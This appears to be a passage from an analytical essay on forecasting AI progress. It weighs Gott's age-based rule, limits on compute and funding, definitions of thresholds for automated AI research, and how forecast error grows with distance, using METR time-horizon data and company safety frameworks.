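The astrophysicist Gott (1993) introduced this argument to estimate how long the human species would last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts its origin. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the wall's history, in which case it would stand for between 2 years 8 months and 24 years more. It fell 20 years after his visit.

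To apply the rule to AI, a forecaster has to decide when the trend began. Alexander's version counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's trend sped up around 2024.

| Chance of ending within | Counting from 2019 (7 years) | Counting from 2024 (about 3 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8% | 16% |
| 2 years | 22% | 40% |
| 5 years | 42% | 63% |

The second column applies to a forecast that uses the recent doubling time. "Ending" in this rule means any change of pace, including another speed-up.

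The 22% also depends on treating seven years as the trend's median remaining life rather than its average. Alexander describes the rule as Lindy's law, the idea that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. But in the formula above, the average remaining life is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the distribution of lifetimes that follows if the average remaining life is proportional to age. If the average remaining life equals the age, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

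### Objections to the rule

Caves, a physicist, found that Gott's argument fails once the age is known. Gott's rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a 50% chance of living past 100. It gives a prisoner who knows that a 30-minute timer has run for 20 minutes a two-thirds chance of having at least 10 more minutes, even though exactly 10 remain. In both cases, the rule leaves out what people know about total lifetimes.

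The correct procedure is to start with a probability distribution for the total lifetime, rule out lifetimes shorter than the present age, and rescale the rest. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this procedure gives Gott's rule only if the starting probability density is proportional to 1/T². Under this Pareto distribution, half of the trends that reach any given age, whether a week or a century, go on to reach twice that age. Caves accepts the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

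Caves also proposed a test. In 1999 colleagues supplied the ages of 24 pet dogs, and Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. The odds were two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Gott reports a better result in *Space Longevity*, where the 95% version of the formula was right for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. The two results are compatible. About half the members of a collection chosen without regard to age are in the first half of their lives, so the formula does well on average, even though it underestimates how long puppies have left to live and overestimates it for old dogs. A forecaster with a single trend doesn't know whether it is more like a puppy or an old dog.

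Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, add that the argument assumes the phenomenon will eventually end. That assumption is safe for growth that depends on chips and electricity. The assumption that there is no known time scale is much less safe, because data centres have construction schedules and companies have budgets.

### Trends that broke and trends that didn't

Alexander's examples of wrongly predicted plateaus include solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. UN forecasters also kept expecting falling birth rates to level off. South Korea's fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly.

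Other trends have stopped. The official airspeed record rose from 975 km/h in 1945 to 1,822 in 1956 and about 3,530 in 1976, where it remains. Alexander attributes the halt to the limits of the engines and an unwillingness to pay for anything better. The clock speed of Intel's processors doubled about every 2.8 years, from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3,800 in 2004. Faster chips then became too hot to cool, and today's fastest desktop processors run at around 6,000 megahertz, less than twice the 2004 speed.

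In 2004, Gott's rule would have given the 26-year-old clock-speed trend only a 7% chance of ending within two years. An engineer measuring the heat chips produced had much better grounds for a forecast. Total computing capacity kept growing after clock speeds stalled, because manufacturers put more processors on each chip. Something similar happened in AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines in late 2024 declaring that scaling was dead, and the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But reasoning models kept time horizons growing, and faster than before.

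These cases don't give a base rate, because people picked them after the outcome was known. Alexander was collecting embarrassing predictions of a plateau, and a sceptic could collect cases where progress stalled, such as airspeed, clock speeds and supersonic airliners. Repeated failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they appear, because many can come from a single trend. Someone who announces every year that a 20-year trend is about to stop will be wrong 19 times and right once. To get a fair sample, one would use a fixed rule to choose many technological trends as they stood in, say, 1990, and count how many continued for another two, five and ten years.

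### How long spending on compute can grow

Forecasters who know something about the causes of a trend can ask how long each input will keep growing. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI's figures, spending has grown 3.5 times a year and computing power per dollar 1.49 times, which multiply to 5.2. If spending stopped growing, compute would double about every 21 months instead of every five, a quarter of the present pace. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly predicts that growth will become three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029.

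The leading companies can postpone this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. They would then have about 80% within five years. But Epoch AI now finds that new capacity is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total grew at that rate, the two companies would use all of it in about three and a half years, or by late 2029.

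To maintain fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI is dramatically speeding up economic growth by then. It doesn't predict that growth will stop, because even constant spending adds chips every year and the chips improve.

Money could run out sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that five of the largest data-centre builders were on course to be spending more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, which would make them dependent on lenders and investors. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that companies may cut back sharply if revenue disappoints. By autumn there was little sign of cutbacks. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors supplied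 for an expansion Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

### Electricity, construction and data

In 2024, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be possible by 2030, which would be as large a step up from the models of the time as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. It predicted that electricity would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise found that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could feasibly keep growing to 2030.

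Larger data centres take longer to build, which is a reason to doubt that the trend will continue. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted on this basis that each further tenfold increase in compute would take longer. One of its examples was Meta's Hyperion site, then due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028, and estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. It also reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Construction times have therefore slowed growth less than the paper suggested.

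Text written by people is also limited. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that developers will run out of it at about the time compute growth slows. Synthetic data and training by trial and error can replace some of it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, convert a forecast of compute into a forecast of METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If g stands for a yearly growth rate (in logarithms), then

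g(horizon) = γ · [g(training compute) + g(efficiency)]

γ measures how much the horizon lengthens when a developer uses more compute with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

They next assume that better methods come from experiments that use compute, and that ideas get harder to find. Over time, efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple r of the growth in experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the equation becomes

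g(horizon) = γ · (1 + r) · g(compute)

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon, which doubles its doubling time.

As a partial check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the methods hardly differ. After they allowed for differences between models and benchmarks, a single value of γ accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This rose to 95% when they corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute, though the returns seemed to fall off slightly at the top.

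Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80% success was seven years later than the simple trend implies. When they assumed that returns fall off at the top, even the one-week horizon came seven years later than the simple trend implies, instead of two.

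A slowdown delays distant thresholds most because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. The table shows the effect if compute growth falls to a quarter of its present rate at the start of 2029 and the horizon's growth falls in proportion. It starts from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 and uses a threshold of 2,000 hours, about a year of human work.

| Doubling time before 2029 | Horizon at the end of 2028 | 2,000 hours without the slowdown | 2,000 hours with it |
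|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 8,000 hours | May 2028 | May 2028 |
| 7 months | about 610 hours | end of 2029 | end of 2032 |

At the faster rate, the slowdown comes too late to matter for this threshold.

The most doubtful assumption is that better methods depend so closely on compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that efficiency improves 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at its old rate while compute grew only 1.49-fold a year, then with γ at 0.454 the horizon would double every 12 months at the lowest estimate and every 4 months at the highest. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

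### Whether reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost

The speed-up since 2024 is hard to explain if the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, because training compute did not accelerate by a comparable amount.

One explanation for the faster growth is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. Developers could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute only while it used a tiny part of the training budget. If it began at 1% of the budget and its share grew fivefold a year, it would reach 25% after two years and the whole budget before the end of the third. The horizon might then return to doubling every seven months.

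This argument is more specific than the general claim that exponentials end, because it gives a reason for a slowdown and a rough date, 2026 or 2027. The slowdown hasn't appeared so far, since METR's November estimate was still a doubling every 3.6 months. But the predicted period isn't over, and developers rarely publish how they divide their training budgets. Even if growth does slow, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 leave the trend permanently two years ahead of where it would have been.

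### Whether the trend needs new breakthroughs

Many sceptics think that current methods will level off and that further progress will require a new paradigm. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies that a new paradigm needn't take long to arrive, and lists the advances that led to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design these models use) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024.

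The last three came in the 16 years after 2010, or about one every five years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another is 31% within two years and 61% within five. A commenter on the forum post *A Bear Case* objects that one may not be enough. At the same rate, the chance of at least two within five years is only 24%.

These percentages are very rough, because whoever compiles a list of breakthroughs decides what counts as one, and recent breakthroughs may look more frequent only because people remember them better. The next one may already exist unrecognized, just as nobody recognized the full importance of the transformer in 2017. But the calculation does show that needing a breakthrough could mean a delay of a few years as well as one of decades.

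### Whether AI can keep its own progress going

AI could also make up for a slowdown in other inputs by doing research. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. Zvi reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that analysis. According to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

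How much this could offset a compute slowdown depends on the model of research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that

pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

Productivity rises as AI improves, by up to tenfold between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Halving research compute cuts the pace of progress by 29%, and a 41% rise in productivity is enough to restore it.

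The two models make very different predictions about what happens if compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, growth in the time horizon slows towards zero, because ideas get harder to find and only more compute can compensate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, progress continues at the same pace with constant compute, and speeds up as AI improves productivity. Data from a company whose research compute had stayed level for a year or two would help decide between them, but every leading developer's compute has been growing rapidly.

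Research may get a smaller share of compute even as the total grows. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that customers' demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to supply them is growing three- to fourfold. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for experiments, although customers' payments help to buy more chips.

### Which approach to trust

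The age rule applies only to trends without known time scales, so in AI it is best used to allow for causes nobody has listed, such as a war that cuts off chip supplies. Counting from 2024, it gives a 16% chance that the recent pace will change within seven months, roughly the time needed to reach a one-month horizon. Companies have already financed and begun building much of the computing capacity for that period, so the inputs give little reason to raise this figure.

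For thresholds that the trend would reach in 2029 or later, forecasters should rely mainly on the inputs, because several separate constraints on compute could take effect around then. They should state when compute growth slows, by how much, and whether the gains from better methods and AI assistance slow with it. If they can't defend an answer about those gains, they should calculate the date both ways, because the choice can change the doubling time by a factor of three or more.

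## Defining the threshold

A crossing date also depends on the threshold, Y∗. A forecaster can define it as a level on the measured axis, such as a time horizon of 167 hours, or as an effect in the world, such as faster economic growth or automated research.

A trend line makes it easy to put a date on a given level of the axis, but reaching that level may change little. Fox, assuming a doubling every seven months, expected AI to manage a week's work by 2028, a month's by 2029 and a year's by 2031. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, a working week, in September 2026. Yet when Epoch AI tested Astra's successor and five other models on work done by Epoch's own staff, none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

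The forecaster also has to say whether the threshold is in working hours or calendar hours. METR's 167 hours is a month of full-time work, but it is also almost exactly a calendar week, which has 168 hours. A "week-long task" can therefore mean 40 hours or 168, a difference of 2.1 doublings. That difference amounts to over seven months at the recent rate and over fourteen at the older one.

Most people want to know when an effect will occur, but a trend only shows how a measure changes over time. To predict the date of the effect, a forecaster needs a linking premise, which is a claim that the effect will occur once the measure reaches a certain level. If the level is wrong, the date will be wrong too, and choosing another level won't help if none would bring about the effect.

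### AI that transforms the economy

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition depends only on the AI's consequences, not on its specific capabilities, and those consequences may take a long time to show. Economic historians estimate that British income per person grew by well under 1% a year until about 1830, half a century after James Watt's steam engine went on sale, so someone with perfect statistics in 1800 could have missed the industrial revolution.

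Cotra quantified the definition in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. The world economy's growth rate rose about tenfold over the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. By analogy, transformative AI would have to raise growth from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. At 25% a year, the world economy would double about every three years, compared with every 28 years at 2.5%. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year in 2021.

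Cotra's assumption about profitable use has a large effect on the date. It lets software count as transformative before businesses have adopted it, so slow adoption doesn't delay crossing the threshold. But growth statistics then can't show whether the threshold has been crossed, because that depends on an estimate of how fast the economy would grow if adoption were complete. Without the assumption, the threshold is easy to observe but arrives later, by however long adoption takes.

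### AI that automates its own development

Other definitions concern AI research, which is closer to what METR measures. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. This definition specifies whom the AI replaces but doesn't give a time horizon. For the similar "superhuman coder" of AI 2027, Jurkovic's central estimate was a horizon of a month and a half at 80% success, and other estimates run to many years. A horizon of a hundred working years is 10.2 doublings above a one-month horizon, so AI would reach it three years later if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and six years later if it doubles every seven months.

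Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, treats AI research as automated in either of two cases. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. The second, called "dramatic acceleration", requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

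Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times the compute and methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so one year at double the rate has to bring the same. An 18-fold gain, twice the ordinary gain, would be only 1.3 years' worth of progress.

Anthropic distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. In the same example, suppose compute still triples each year, but researchers who are twice as productive fit two years of better methods into one. The gain is 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of progress at the old pace. To reach 81, or two years of progress, without extra compute, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before.

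OpenAI set two levels for self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This second criterion for "Critical" requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic requires a twofold one. If the pace of progress doubled every year, a company would go from twofold to fivefold in about 16 months, but if the pace settled at twofold, the company would never reach fivefold.

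OpenAI also aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express. Almost any useful result would meet that description, so the goal is a poor threshold until someone specifies how much progress counts.

### How far the definition moves the date

In 2023, Grace and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment on how the choice of threshold affects forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asking others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though the questions sound nearly equivalent, since occupations consist of tasks.

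Whether a definition says "any", "most" or "every" can also change the date of the threshold by years. If ten abilities are each equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, independently of the others, the median wait is five years for a given ability, eight months for the first of the ten, and nine years and four months for the last. AI is far better at some things than others, so when a definition uses "every", the date depends on whatever AI learns last.

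The Forecasting Research Institute used a definition of that kind in spring 2026, asking experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

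Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, as Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures for automated research, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

| Threshold | Date | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of progress in one, at Anthropic | November 2026 | Anthropic's own determination |
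| 50% time horizon of 167 hours | April to November 2027 | GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 or 7 months |
| Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 | Todd's extrapolation |
| Nearly all of that research automated | End of 2027 | Todd's extrapolation, as a plausible outcome |
| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 to 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute medians |

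These dates come from different people using different methods, so the definitions don't explain all of the gap. But two people could agree about everything in the first four rows and still give dates twenty years apart for "when AI takes over".

### From a long time horizon to an effect

How reliable an AI has to be depends on how easily someone can check its work. A model that succeeds half the time is valuable to a mathematician with a proof checker, which rejects the failures. An agent that has to complete 20 tasks in a row with nobody checking needs a success rate of about 97% on each task to finish all 20 half the time. For that use, a 50% horizon of a month is too lenient a threshold, and so is an 80% horizon.

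The measure also leaves out context. METR mostly times people who are new to a project, so a model with a one-month horizon can do what a capable newcomer does in a month. Replacing an employee may also require knowledge of the organisation that the employee has built up over years, which METR's self-contained tasks don't test.

The remaining difficulty is that a job or a research project contains many kinds of work, and AI may speed up only some of them. If it does most of the work k times as fast but leaves a share s at the old speed, then

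overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of work left at the old speed, s, limits how much the whole can speed up. If s is a tenth, a 12-fold speed-up of the rest makes the whole 5.7 times as fast, and even an infinite speed-up of the rest would make the whole only ten times as fast. OpenAI's agents still need help with most tasks in several kinds of research work, so s is unlikely to be small yet.

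Anthropic's figures for 2026 differ widely depending on which part of AI development they measure. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. Staff using its newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speedup on part of the work would produce a 1.9-fold speedup overall if AI did not speed up the other 48%. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity, or limited computing power for experiments may have slowed them down.

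Kwa (2026) concludes from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The gain depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If coding and everything else contribute equally, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of the rest, a common economic formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8. If coding contributes only a third, the gain is the cube root of 8, which is 2.

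A commenter on Kwa's note considers the opposite case, where other work is a strict bottleneck and extra code is useless without more of it. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on that other work. Even if writing code took no time, they could only double the other work, so they would need only twice as much code. The observed rise was eightfold, so either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the new code adds little. Another comment gives an example of how the new code could add little, in which developers test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

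A forecaster who equates a time horizon with automated research makes an assumption at each step: from tasks to code, from code to researchers' output, and from output to the pace of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged in the spring that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the jump to Mythos.

### Whether there is a threshold to find

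In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. They expect no moment for AGI as recognizable as when a nuclear weapon first worked, because AGI's economic effects depend on what people do with it over decades.

Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explains the delay. Inventing a method, building products from it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate processes, each with its own speed. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing a steam engine with a motor achieved little until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

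If adoption takes decades, the slope of the capability trend matters much less for economic forecasts. Halving a seven-month doubling time brings a one-month horizon about seven months closer, but an effect that needs another twenty years of reorganisation would still be about twenty years away.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If that gap is growing, a time horizon measured mostly on verifiable tasks will increasingly overstate AI's ability to do the work that most occupations involve.

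The usual reply is that AI research faces fewer of these delays. A laboratory's staff can use a new model before customers can. Their work is already digital, they know the model's weaknesses, and they don't have to persuade a hospital or a ministry to change its procedures. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

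AI research might have a true threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper introduced by METR, models whether AI's help with research could become strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. If the feedback is too weak, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the speed-up fades, whereas stronger feedback lets improvements build on one another. The threshold is a rate of return on research, so it doesn't correspond to any particular time horizon.

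Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Their argument is strong against anyone who uses METR's chart to predict directly when the economy will grow or occupations will be lost. It is much weaker against thresholds inside a laboratory, where the people who build the technology also adopt it. Someone who expects faster research to transform the economy soon afterwards needs a second premise linking the laboratory to everyone else, and adoption delays apply fully to that premise.

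### Making a threshold that someone can check

A good threshold is observable, its wording is fixed before the results come in, and a named judge decides whether AI has met it. Anthropic's threshold has had problems on all three counts.

The wording of Anthropic's research threshold has changed several times. An early version, archived by ETO AGORA as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, covered AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". In March 2025 Anthropic separated these into two thresholds. Its February 2026 rewrite referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress. The later wording is better, but a 2024 forecast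 about "Anthropic's research threshold" no longer has a clear outcome.

The words "observe or expect" make it hard to say what would count as an observation. In its November filing, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. Anyone who had forecast the date would still need to know which statement to judge the forecast by.

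Anthropic also judges for itself whether its models have crossed the threshold. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Todd reports that Anthropic surveyed 18 of its researchers about Mythos Preview, and one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

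In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

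The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. METR's interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and Rodriguez reports that Ord, using the same scores, gets only about 1.4 after allowing for the larger training run behind Mythos. A threshold at exactly 2 therefore needs rules for one-off jumps and for uncertain results. A forecaster could require the whole 95% interval to be above 2, or only the central estimate. METR's October result would fail both tests, though it would fail the second only narrowly.

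A checkable threshold for a level on the axis is easy to write: "By the end of 2027, METR will have published a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours for a publicly released model." One for an economic effect is nearly as easy: "The World Bank will report growth in world output above 10% for some year before 2035." The statistics would arrive months late, but the wording would be unambiguous. A threshold for automated research is harder to write because the best evidence is inside the companies. A forecaster can name METR as the judge and fix the index, the baseline and the rules for jumps and uncertainty, but METR can give a verdict only if the company lets it see the data.

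## Calculating a crossing date with its uncertainty

In February 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was Claude Opus 4.6's, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's one-month threshold of 167 hours was 3.8 doublings away. At the long-run rate of seven months per doubling, reaching it would take about 27 months. At four months per doubling, close to the 131 days METR had fitted to models since 2023, it would take about 15 months. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval.

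| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at 4 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

At four months per doubling, the wait ranges from 5 to 20 months, depending on the starting horizon. That 15-month spread is wider than the 11 months between the two dates in the middle row, so the starting horizon was the larger source of uncertainty.

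The crossing date also depends on which model the calculation starts from. Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee notes that nobody could tell whether the jump was real or a statistical artifact. Starting from GPT-5.2's 6 hours in December 2025 gives July 2027 at the faster rate, two months later than starting from Opus 4.6, and about October 2028 at the slower rate, five months later.

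GPT-6 Astra provided a partial test seven months later, in September 2026. Starting from 12 hours, a seven-month doubling time predicted a horizon of 24 hours by then, and a four-month doubling time predicted 40. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours. Starting from 66 hours, a four-month doubling time predicted 222 hours, which now looks wrong, though GPT-6 Astra's plausible range of 12 to 270 hours still includes that figure.

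### The calculation with the latest values

The table below starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and uses both METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the older one. It adds a threshold of 2,000 hours and a 30-fold gap, or 4.9 doublings, between benchmark tasks and real work.

| Threshold | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours on METR's tasks | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
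| 2,000 hours on METR's tasks | 5.6 | May 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 167 hours of real work | 7.0 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| 2,000 hours of real work | 10.6 | November 2029 | November 2032 |

The gap of 30 comes from Naam's figures for 80% success, but the 40 hours are for 50% success. OpenAI's data suggest a gap nearer 18 at that level, which would make the dates in the last two rows earlier by 0.7 doublings, or three to five months.

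We can find which input has the largest effect by varying one at a time and holding the others at middle values (40 hours, a doubling time of five months and a gap of 30).

| Input and its range | Spread for 167 hours on METR's tasks | Spread for 2,000 hours of real work |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon, 12 to 270 hours | 22 months | 22 months |
| Doubling time, 3.6 to 7 months | 7 months | 36 months |
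| Gap, 18- to 33-fold | does not apply | 4 months |

With these ranges, the doubling time becomes the larger source of uncertainty beyond about 6.6 doublings. But the choice of threshold matters more than either source. At five months per doubling, going from the first threshold to the second moves the date by 42 months.

In the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised a further problem with the 2,000-hour dates. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide, because each step depends on the one before, but people usually split a year of software work into pieces that take weeks. If every long project divides that way, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks could keep going on a project of any size, and its time horizon would then rise very quickly. Cotra doubts that this fully works, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, it's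 a reason to think the trend could reach 2,000 hours early, and that reaching it would mean less than it seems to.

### Why the error grows with distance

The sums so far treat the trend as a line that continues exactly. Real trends wander, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far forecasts of this kind go astray. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

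log y(t) = log y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average change per step, usually a year, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts the series. In ordinary regression, a value above the fitted line is a temporary deviation, and the next value will probably be closer to the line. After a surprisingly good model, a forecaster using regression expects progress to fall back towards the line, while one using a random walk extends the trend from the new level. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

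Their forecast takes the latest value and adds the average change over the last m steps, once for each of the τ steps ahead. It has two sources of error. The future shocks are unknown, and since τ independent shocks each have variance K², together they contribute K²τ. The drift is also only an estimate. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the estimated drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two gives

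error variance = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Close to the present, the shocks contribute most of the error. The two terms are equal at τ = m, when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that the uncertain drift contributes more. If the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m steps, the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

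### How the model did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested this on technologies ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. For each past date, they forecast later costs from the five yearly changes before it and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with distance about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice what a plain random walk implies. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that 63% of each year's underlying shock carries over into the next year's change. They chose that percentage to fit the errors, and averaging separate estimates for the individual technologies gave only about 25%. The series were too short to determine which percentage is right.

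Errors fell as m, the amount of history used, rose from 4 to 16, as expected if the underlying rates are fairly stable. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, with K rising almost in proportion to the rate of improvement.

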